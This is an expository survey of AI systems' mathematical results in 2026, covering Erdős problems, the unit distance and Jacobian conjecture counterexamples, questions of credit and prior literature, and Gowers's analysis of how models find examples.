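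Zeng and colleagues tried PatternMiner on five problems from a well-known list that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. Each problem concerns a family of numbers known or expected from theory never to be negative. In four of the problems, the task is to find what the numbers count.

| Problem | Sessions | New results | Known results found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | none | two bounds |
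| Schubert structure constants | 61 | limits of a standard test for zeros; a positivity inequality | two conditions |
| Character-table row sums | 33 | a formula and a fast algorithm for some cases | formulas for one family |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | restrictions on a possible counterexample | one theorem |
| Monomial immanants | 32 | positivity for a larger family | none |

It solved none of the five problems as Stanley posed them, but it proved new theorems about four of them. The Schubert inequality settled two conjectures that other mathematicians had posed earlier in 2026. OpenAI soon superseded the Kazhdan–Lusztig result by settling the whole question behind it.

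The Kronecker problem is the clearest example of this cycle. Each Kronecker coefficient is determined by three partitions of a number $n$, which are ways of writing $n$ as a sum. The agent trained a model to predict which coefficients are zero, and the model relied mostly on the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to the rule that a coefficient is zero if, after subtracting each largest part from $n$, one of the three results exceeds the sum of the other two. For $n=10$ and largest parts 9, 9 and 5, the results are 1, 1 and 5, so the coefficient is zero. The rule is correct, but specialists already knew it. The agent then guessed that a similar rule holds for the two largest parts of each partition, but a counterexample refuted this.

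Examining the trained models mostly recovered known theorems in the Schubert problem too. The new theorems came largely from studying the examples that known rules failed to explain, and from algebra. A small experiment by Zeng and colleagues does favour looking inside the models. They gave two agents the same predictions of a trained network and asked each for a mathematical rule. One agent could also see how the predictions changed when the researchers swapped parts of the network's internal activity between examples. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 unseen pairs, against 174 for the other agent's rule, but each agent had only one session. In another test, the best feature that a standard interpretation tool extracted from a network did no better than a random combination of the network's activations.

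The most telling failure also came in the Schubert problem. A standard test for zeros keeps some of the dimensions in the problem and ignores the others. The agent found a zero that the test misses unless it keeps five dimensions, then one that needs six, then one that needs seven, and it kept collecting such examples until the researchers told it to look for a construction that works for every size. It then proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero. The agent had the data and could handle the proof, but it didn't generalize from the examples by itself.

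Agents also misapplied published theorems because they missed conditions stated pages earlier in the same paper. The comparison between PatternMiner and LLMs working alone is not very informative, since each LLM had 15 minutes per problem and PatternMiner had 205 sessions in total.

### Which conjectures are worth proving

A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, but there is no comparable test for whether a conjecture is interesting. A computer can generate endless true statements, such as "7 is less than 8", that are of no mathematical interest.

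In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician (AM), which represented concepts as short programs and kept modifying them. For instance, a program that checked whether two lists had the same length represented equality of numbers. AM chose which concept to work on next using hundreds of hand-written rules that Lenat had modelled on the experience of mathematicians. Lenat reported that AM had rediscovered that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, as well as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Critics replied that he had read too much into the output. He later conceded that any system that writes enough short programs of this kind will write some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated concepts. One of the rules even raised the priority of whatever the user had just mentioned. Some of the judgement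 about what was interesting therefore came from Lenat rather than AM. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) points out that hand-written rules also limited how far such systems could grow.

Recent work tries to measure how interesting a conjecture is. Das converts a conjecture's text into a list of numbers and scores it by its distance from the lists for well-known conjectures. This measures resemblance, and a statement can resemble a famous conjecture without being interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, started from the theorems mathematicians single out. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Gangloff took pairs of theorems from the same area, one marked and one not, and measured how often a given score ranks the marked one higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

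| Score | Marked theorem ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 69% |
| Fifteen or so features of statement and proof, combined | 78% |
| LLM judge that sees only the statement | 76% |
| Features and judge together | 81% |

Mathematicians favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas. Contributors who mark results, curators who compile lists, and authors who name theorems in the library have very similar preferences, and preferences are also similar across branches of mathematics. Knowing how often later theorems used a result did not improve predictions of mathematicians' interest in it, so interest can be predicted as soon as the proof exists.

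A conjecture, though, has no proof yet. In ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone picked out the results that authors mention in their introductions only 53% of the time, and an LLM judge did so 67% of the time. The features did worst at choosing which of several similar statements to keep, which every conjecture generator must do. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and had an LLM write dull variants of them, such as weaker versions or special cases. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing.

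New definitions are even harder to judge, because their value depends on what people later do with them. The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, decided in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) to measure only proofs. Its organisers value finding good conjectures and definitions at least as much as proving things, but wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it.

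## Solving problems by recalling and combining known methods

Some open problems can be solved without a new idea. The answer may already be in a paper that nobody connected with the question, or a standard method may work once someone tries it. Other problems need methods from separate fields that nobody has combined. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature has an advantage in all three cases. These cases deserve very different amounts of credit, but readers can't tell from the output which one occurred, because the model writes out a proof in each case.

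Most of the evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered cash for some of the answers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by early 2026 listed 1,179 problems and marked 41% as solved.

### Answers already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 on Bloom's list looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT for a reference, where he would once have searched Google, and it gave him one immediately, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then tried more problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten "open" problems for which they found published solutions this way, and ten more for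 which they found published partial progress.

On Bloom's site, "open" roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none. Such searches can easily miss a solution. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question. A language model can match a paper to a question by content even when the two share no keywords, which a keyword search can't do.

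People who ask a model for a proof can also overlook a solution that has already been published. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted an LLM's solution to Erdős problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

### The sweep of 700 problems

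Google DeepMind had already tried the whole list. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia has a component that checks proofs written in ordinary language, and this component passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded those, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what they found:

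- 137 answers were wrong.
- 50 were correct answers to a question Erdős had not meant, often because of a misprint or a different reading of a technical term.
- 12 were too ambiguous to grade.
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

The 13 were a mixture.

| What Aletheia did | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution known | 652, 1051 |
| Solved one part of the problem, with no earlier solution known | 654, 1040 |
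| Found a solution that people later located in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Pointed to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Four of the 13 results look new. That count was once nine, had dropped to five when the paper first came out, and later fell to four, always because someone found earlier literature and never because a proof failed. Also, 13 out of 700 doesn't measure how often the agent can prove things. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, the 13 include literature searches, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

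In Problem 652, Aletheia applied a known method to a new question. Each of $n$ points in the plane has some number of different distances to the others, and these counts can be ranked from lowest to highest. Erdős asked whether the $k$-th lowest count, divided by $\sqrt n$, must eventually grow with $k$. If $k$ points each have fewer than $\alpha\sqrt n$ distances, then fewer than $k\alpha\sqrt n$ circles centered on them pass through the other points, and each remaining point lies on $k$ of these circles. A theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often points and circles can meet, which forces $\alpha$ to be at least a constant times $k^{1/4}$, so the answer is yes. Aletheia had the right argument, but it cited the theorem with the wrong exponents from a 1992 paper in which the team could find no such result.

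Problem 654 needed even less. It asks whether, among $n$ points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia placed points at $\pm$ powers of 2 on the horizontal axis and $\pm$ powers of 3 on the vertical axis. Any point on one axis is equally far from the two points of each mirror-image pair on the other, so no point has more than $3n/4$ different distances to the others. Aletheia got a harder version wrong, in which Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line.

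Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They judge that none of the four new solutions would be enough for a research paper by itself, and that only Problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, would have been at all difficult for the right expert. The solution to 1051 led to a paper in which people and AI generalised the result together.

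### Why this list was within reach

Mathematicians give several reasons for the run of AI results on Erdős problems. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which language models handle better than other areas, and they range from exercises to famous conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that Bloom had already collected the problems and worked out sensible versions of the unclear ones. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider consequences, so a mathematician gains little by solving one. A model, however, costs little enough to run on the whole list. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

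Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. In January 2026 this approach produced a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, but Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by Carl Pomerance.

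The solution to Problem 1196, which Price found with ChatGPT in April, is a better candidate for a new approach. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi reports that specialists had always begun by translating the question into probability theory. The model worked from the original wording, but Tao thinks its proof still established an implicit link between numbers and probability.

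By mid-2026 the record was much longer, and *From Solvers to Research* sorted it into categories. In about 60 cases AI had done nearly all the work and nobody had identified comparable literature. In about 25 more, comparable literature was found only afterwards, so nearly three in ten of the results that first seemed new had a precedent. In nearly 40 cases the model had built on literature that people already knew about, and in well over 100 cases people had contributed significantly.

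### The unit distance problem

How many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart? A row of points spaced 1 apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer step had length 1. For example, a step of length $\sqrt{65}$ can go 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the two numbers and reversing directions gives 16 such steps. If the grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, every point away from the edges has 16 neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $8n$ pairs.

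The number 65 works well because it is $5\times13$, and both primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, so $5\times13\times17=1105$ gives 32. But the steps also get longer, and the grid must be much wider than the steps. The best compromise gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true for every arrangement. The best upper bound, from 1984, is $n^{4/3}$ up to a constant factor. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

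On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model showed that for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance 1. It was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for this problem, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the write-up with OpenAI's coding tool. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

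The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point $(a,b)$ corresponds to the complex number $a+bi$, a Gaussian integer. In the Gaussian integers, 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 as $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 can give $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$, which are the two kinds of step above. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. The degree $D$ of a number field is the number of whole-number coordinates needed to specify each of its integers, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers.

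A rough count by Terence Tao, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), shows why a larger degree helps. Let $m$ be the product of $t$ primes, each of size about $T$. In the best case each prime splits into $D$ factors, which form $D/2$ mirror-image pairs like $2+i$ and $2-i$. Choosing one factor from every pair gives $2^{Dt/2}$ steps of length $\sqrt m$. The points are the integers of the field whose coordinates have size at most about $\sqrt m$, so there are $n\approx(\sqrt m)^D\approx T^{Dt/2}$ of them. The number of neighbours of each point is then about

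$$2^{Dt/2}\approx n^{\log 2/\log T}.$$

Erdős keeps $D$ at 2 and uses more and more primes. There are only so many small primes, so $T$ has to grow and the exponent tends to 0. Fixing the primes and increasing $D$ instead keeps both $T$ and the exponent constant.

This best case ignores two sources of loss. In fields of high degree the integers can be spread more thinly, and factorisation into primes stops being unique, so many of the chosen combinations of factors don't correspond to a number. In most families of fields these losses outgrow the gain. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem gives families, called class field towers, in which the loss is only a fixed factor for each unit of degree. Building such a tower using $\ell$ primes makes that factor roughly $e^{c\ell\log\ell}$. The theorem also allows about $\ell^2$ primes to split completely, and each contributes a factor to the gain, so the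 gain exceeds the loss for large $\ell$. The points lie in the plane because every element of these fields is a complex number.

A gain of a fixed factor in each dimension can change an exponent. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) gives a small example. The set $\{0,2,3,4,7,11,12,14\}$ has 26 different sums of two elements but only 25 differences. Pairs of elements from the set, added or subtracted coordinate by coordinate, have $26^2$ sums and $25^2$ differences, and $d$-tuples have $26^d$ and $25^d$. The number of sums is therefore the number of differences raised to the power of about 1.012 for every $d$.

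### What was known and why people missed it

Nearly every piece of the proof was already in the literature. Mathematicians had used class field towers to construct good error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to build towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the model's proof required. The proof turns combinations of factors into actual numbers by sorting the combinations into classes and dividing two from the same class. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar step in 2007 for a different purpose. Even the idea of looking for a counterexample in number fields was not entirely new. The model's proof was new in letting the degree of the number fields grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane.

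Bloom says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to try to disprove what Erdős believed, have faith that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to know that suitable towers exist. Will Sawin adds that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field and taking ever more primes gives exactly Erdős's old bound. The calculation therefore gives no sign that the choice of field matters, and so no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He considered increasing the degree but found the prospect "very scary", because there are many ways to set up such a construction and most of them fail.

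The model's record of its reasoning, which OpenAI published in abridged form, suggests how it got past this obstacle. Arul Shankar, who read it, says that most of it consists of attempts to find a counterexample. The model quickly went through ideas from many fields, then methodically worked out the proof once it reached the decisive one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine commentators would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying it if anyone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a particular reason to.

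### What people did with the method

The model's proof gave no value for $\delta$. Sawin noticed that a single splitting prime is enough if high powers of it are used. With the prime 101, Alon and colleagues got an exponent of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised it to 1.014. Within days, contributors to the forum MathOverflow, several of them working with ChatGPT, reached 1.0358, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*. Sawin also showed that methods of this type cannot exceed about 1.243, so they will not reach the upper bound of 4/3.

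Other mathematicians, with help from Anthropic's model Mythos, simplified the proof to a version that uses only fields generated by square roots. Tao places this version between the other two.

| Construction | Degree of the field | Number of primes | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | fixed | grows | $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ |
| Mythos, 2026 | grows | grows | $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ |
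| OpenAI, 2026 | grows | fixed | $n^{1+c}$ |

Tao can easily imagine that people or AI might have found the Mythos version first, as a natural modification of Erdős's, and continued from there.

The method also settled a second well-known question. The numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two elements but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 have 19 products but 55 sums. The sum-product conjecture holds that for any large set $A$, at least one of these counts must be close to $|A|^2$, where $|A|$ is the size of the set. By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues had disproved it for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). They multiplied a box of integers in a high-degree field by a box of units, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers. Both counts are then at most $|A|^{2-c}$, where $c$ is about one millionth.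 The OpenAI result had prompted them to try, but they found nearly all of the proof themselves, and GPT-5.5 Pro contributed one short lemma. The conjecture stayed open for whole numbers, the original case. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proved that the construction cannot work inside any single number field.

*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) addresses a question about points and lines. The author had the idea of using fields of high degree and hoped to reach an exponent of $4/5$. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested a different set of points inside those fields, which gave the best possible exponent, $2/3$.

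Sawin explains why number fields are unlikely to help much with another Erdős problem, finding the fewest distinct distances that $n$ points can have. A splitting prime at least doubles the number of steps in the unit distance problem, but in the distinct distances problem a small prime $p$ gains only a factor of about $1+1/p$, which is too little to offset the loss from using the tower.

### Whether a new combination is new

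Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". They are mostly talking about different things, because the proof combined old tools in a new way.

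Human mathematicians get credit for such combinations. Daniel Litt compares the proof with Zeev Dvir's solution of the Kakeya problem over finite fields, a short and clever argument that settled a well-known question. Timothy Gowers suspects that the problem was of a kind that favours models, but he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, if a person had written it. Within eleven days of the announcement, people resolved the decades-old sum-product conjecture over the real numbers, using only tools they already had access to. Experts learned something new from the combination, so it is hard to call it shallow recall. Still, Bloom is right that it brought no new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have required.

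Shallow recall is a good description of some other results, such as problem 397.

### Credit and unseen training text

Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues had searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and seen no sign that it copied a published solution, but Aletheia may still have learned the solution during training, directly or through some intermediate text. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". A proof assistant can't detect it, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

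Wood raises the same issue about the unit distance paper, which didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Colleagues would assume that a person who left out such references hadn't known the work and had reached the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model trained on most of the literature. Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning record probably shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether they expected an AI company to build a headline result on their papers.

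Outsiders can't search a model's training text, so they look for earlier solutions in public sources, which can show that a result is old but never that it is new. Even specialists miss earlier work in their own field. A partial proof of one of the supposedly unpublished First Proof problems soon turned up in an archived copy of its proposer's own website. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open problems, dropped one after its editors found the answer in the literature. Feng and colleagues spent longer finding out whether the 13 answers were already known, and whether they addressed the intended question, than on any other step, including checking the proofs. This work grows with the number of results, and OpenAI released 372 at once in October 2026.

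## Whether models are better at counterexamples than at proofs

Several of the most famous AI results of 2026 are disproofs. On 19 July, two months after the unit distance result, Levent Alpöge announced in a short social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was also false, with a counterexample he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Successes like these suggest that models may be especially good at finding counterexamples. That would fit the 2024 claim well, because a counterexample can be guessed and then checked, so a model could find one without being very good at deduction.

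### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using a polynomial to compute each new number. The map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y+x^2)$ is easy to undo by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. The map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x^2,y)$ has no inverse, because it sends both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$.

The Jacobian determinant, computed from a map's partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the first map and $2x$ for the second. The second map's determinant is therefore 0 on the line $x=0$, and points just to the left of that line merge with points just to the right. Wherever the determinant is not zero, a map keeps neighbouring points apart. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the question that became the Jacobian conjecture: if a polynomial map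 over the complex numbers has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, then it has a polynomial inverse. Roughly, a polynomial map that never merges neighbouring points should not merge distant ones either.

Many people tried to prove the Jacobian conjecture. In Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the mathematician Melissa Lee mentions claimed proofs by Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both well known, that turned out to contain subtle errors. The valid results covered special cases. Gao (2026) notes in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that mathematicians had proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2 and, for two variables, had verified it up to degree 100. Pinchuk had built a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same point although its Jacobian determinant is never zero.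 This suggested that the conjecture might be false, but did not disprove it, because the conjecture requires a constant determinant and the determinant of Pinchuk's map is not constant.

Alpöge's map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three values

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, as computer algebra software quickly confirms. Yet the map sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to the same place, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. At the second point, $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, so $F_1=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac9{16}=-\tfrac14$, and similar arithmetic gives $F_2=F_3=0$. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked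 all of this in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. They also proved that adding coordinates which the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The conjecture for two variables is still open.

It is easy to write down a map that merges points, or one with a constant determinant, but hard to find a map with both properties. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Three general polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients. Their determinant can have degree 18, which gives it 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. With so many more equations than unknowns, one wouldn't expect a solution without some special reason, and Tao thinks brute force is very unlikely to find one. Even if each coefficient could only be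 $-1$, 0 or 1, there would be more than $10^{171}$ maps to try.

There is a special reason for this, which Tao explains using polynomial multiplication. The product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial is a cubic. A cubic such as $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ arises in three ways, because any of the three factors can be the linear one, so multiplication is a three-to-one map. But if the root of the linear polynomial differs from both roots of the quadratic, a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root came from the linear factor. Pairs of polynomials that are far apart can therefore have the same product, while nearby pairs have different products, provided that one also fixes how the two polynomials share any constant factor.

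This has to become a map from three dimensions to three. A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients. One condition keeps the roots apart and settles the constant factor, and a second fixes a single combination of the cubic's coefficients, which leaves three dimensions on each side. For only one of the three types of second condition, the remaining set of pairs is ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

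Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, rebuilt the map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), which bears on whether a person could have found it. He starts from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. He therefore takes $x+x^2y+x^3z=x(1+xy+x^2z)$ as the third component, so the map cannot be invertible. He then only has to make the Jacobian determinant a nonzero constant. He assumes that the other two components are linear in $z$, with unknown polynomials in $x$ and $y$ as coefficients, which makes the determinant quadratic in $z$. He makes the $z^2$ term vanish and then the $z$ term, each time taking the simplest option that works. Near the end only six unknown numbers remain, and the last condition is $9\lambda^2+12\lambda+4=0$, which gives $\lambda=-\tfrac23$.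 The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

Van den Essen needs no advanced mathematics for this, but he knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student had pointed out to him that one component of Alpöge's map factors. Someone who tried the same simplifications in June would have had no reason to expect them to lead anywhere. It is less clear how the model found the counterexample. When Lee wrote, neither the prompt nor the model's output was public. One guess, in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), is that the model combined some learned intuition with a very large computer search.

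### What counts as a counterexample

On 12 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether models are especially suited to finding counterexamples. He noted that models can also prove difficult theorems, but that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved were settled by counterexamples. He then asked what exactly counts as a counterexample.

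The obvious logical definition of finding a counterexample, proving that an object of a certain kind exists, is too broad. Gowers shows this with Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Written out in full, the theorem begins "there is a number $N$ such that", so Vinogradov proved that a certain kind of number exists. But nobody would say he found an example of an $N$, because all the difficulty is in proving the result for the odd numbers beyond it.

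Gowers compares Vinogradov's theorem with one that Gluskin proved in 1981 about normed spaces, which are spaces with a way of measuring length. A standard measure of how different two such spaces are, called the distance between them, is never more than $n$ in $n$ dimensions. Gluskin showed that for some positive constant $c$ and every $n$, there are two $n$-dimensional spaces at distance at least $cn$. Both theorems have the same logical form, in which a constant exists such that for every $n$ certain objects exist, but everybody thinks of Gluskin's result as an example. The difficulty in Vinogradov's theorem is making three primes add up to the given $n$, whereas spaces of dimension $n$ are easy to find and Gluskin's problem was to find two that are far apart.

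Existence problems also come up throughout the proofs of ordinary theorems. To show that the surface of a doughnut cannot be deformed into a sphere, a topologist looks for a quantity that deformation leaves unchanged but that differs between the two surfaces. Someone who is stuck on a proof by induction looks for a stronger statement that would make the induction work. If models were especially good at existence problems in general, that ought to help them with nearly all of mathematics.

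Whether a result counts as a counterexample depends partly on what people believed beforehand. One of OpenAI's ten results was the first known group that is not sofic, which means roughly that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. OpenAI called it a counterexample, but Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed every group to be sofic, so he would call it an example. Another result concerned the smallest number of points for which colouring every line between pairs of points with one of $k$ colours must produce a triangle of a single colour. With two colours this number is six. OpenAI's model showed that it grows faster than exponentially in $k$. This was a counterexample for the many people who had expected the opposite, but Gowers had once worked on the problem in the direction that proved right and saw it as an example of something he had weakly expected.

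### Eight ways to look for an example

Gowers suspects that the models' success with examples is a side effect of how they search. They know a great deal of mathematics and are fast enough to try many ideas that fail. He lists eight methods that mathematicians use to find examples, and these strengths help more with some methods than with others.

| Method | Illustration | What it mainly calls for, according to Gowers |
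|---|---|---|
| Try the standard objects one after another | Testing a claim about yes/no functions on majority vote and parity | Knowledge and many attempts |
| Combine standard objects by standard constructions | Products and quotients of known groups | He does not say |
| Leave the object unspecified and let the argument show what it must satisfy | Van den Essen's unspecified polynomials | Judgement |
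| Try to prove the opposite, then attack the lemma that the proof would need | A proof that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime must rule out multiples of 41, and $n=41$ gives one | Judgement |
| Guess, work out what went wrong, and guess again | Replacing the points of a near-miss cap set that lie on a line | Judgement |
| Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at a time | A decimal that differs from the $n$th number on a list in its $n$th digit | Knowledge |
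| Choose at random and show that this probably works | Gluskin's pairs of spaces | Knowledge, unless the probabilities need a new idea |
| Show that the objects that fail are negligible | Almost no real number is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients | Knowledge |

The three methods that call for judgement depend on knowing, partway through, whether an approach is making progress. The possible approaches to a problem form a search tree, which branches at every choice. If there are ten options at each choice and the solution is twelve choices deep, the tree has $10^{12}$ paths. Someone who can tell at each point that eight of the ten options are hopeless has only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, left to try. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". He thinks people may keep an advantage on problems whose trees are too deep and have too many branches for even a computer to search without a nose.

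His evidence that models lacked a nose for good approaches in August 2026 is mostly personal. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also often reported that it had reduced the problem to a narrower and more precise question. These reports were encouraging at first, but not after five of them had led to no visible progress. Experts who studied the real successes were often amazed initially, but later felt that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with a small hint.

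Gowers also gives reasons why larger models might not develop a nose for promising approaches. Published proofs hide the dead ends, so a model reads very little about which directions people abandoned. And a system with enough computing power for extensive brute-force search has less need to learn pruning. The first reason seems weaker for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning trains them on their own long attempts, so they too learn by doing. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that succeeds after forty dead ends gets the same reward as a direct one. Gowers suggests penalising both dead ends and answers copied from the literature during training.

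The Jacobian counterexample doesn't settle whether models are better at counterexamples than at proofs. Van den Essen's route uses unspecified polynomials and a series of well-judged simplifications, and Gowers thinks this kind of search needs good judgement about what to try. If the model followed a similar route, it already had some of that judgement, but if it tried a huge number of candidate forms, it may have had none.

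### A random sample of conjectures

Because failures mostly go unreported, famous successes are a poor guide to how often models find counterexamples. To avoid this problem, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested a model on a random sample. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints into a dataset called OpenConjecture, used LLMs to filter out those already settled, picked 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave each conjecture to an OpenAI model, which could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". The model tried unresolved conjectures again in a second and then a third pass, where it also saw the earlier attempts.

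| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Conjectures attempted | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Proposed counterexamples | 49 | 15 | 6 |
| Proposed proofs | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Median cost per conjecture | $0.97 | $0.41 | $1.71 |

In total, there were 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs. A conjecture that went through all three passes cost roughly $3. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed, but no experts checked them. The copy is likely to have the same blind spots as the original, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a rate of solved problems.

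Most of the counterexamples were not hard to find. Among those from the first two passes that survived review, the reviewing model judged about 60% to be "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try. It classified the rest as standard constructions. This is mostly the first method in Gowers's list, with a little of the second. In the third pass, which used a stronger model after the easy cases were gone, five of the six counterexamples were non-trivial modifications of known objects.

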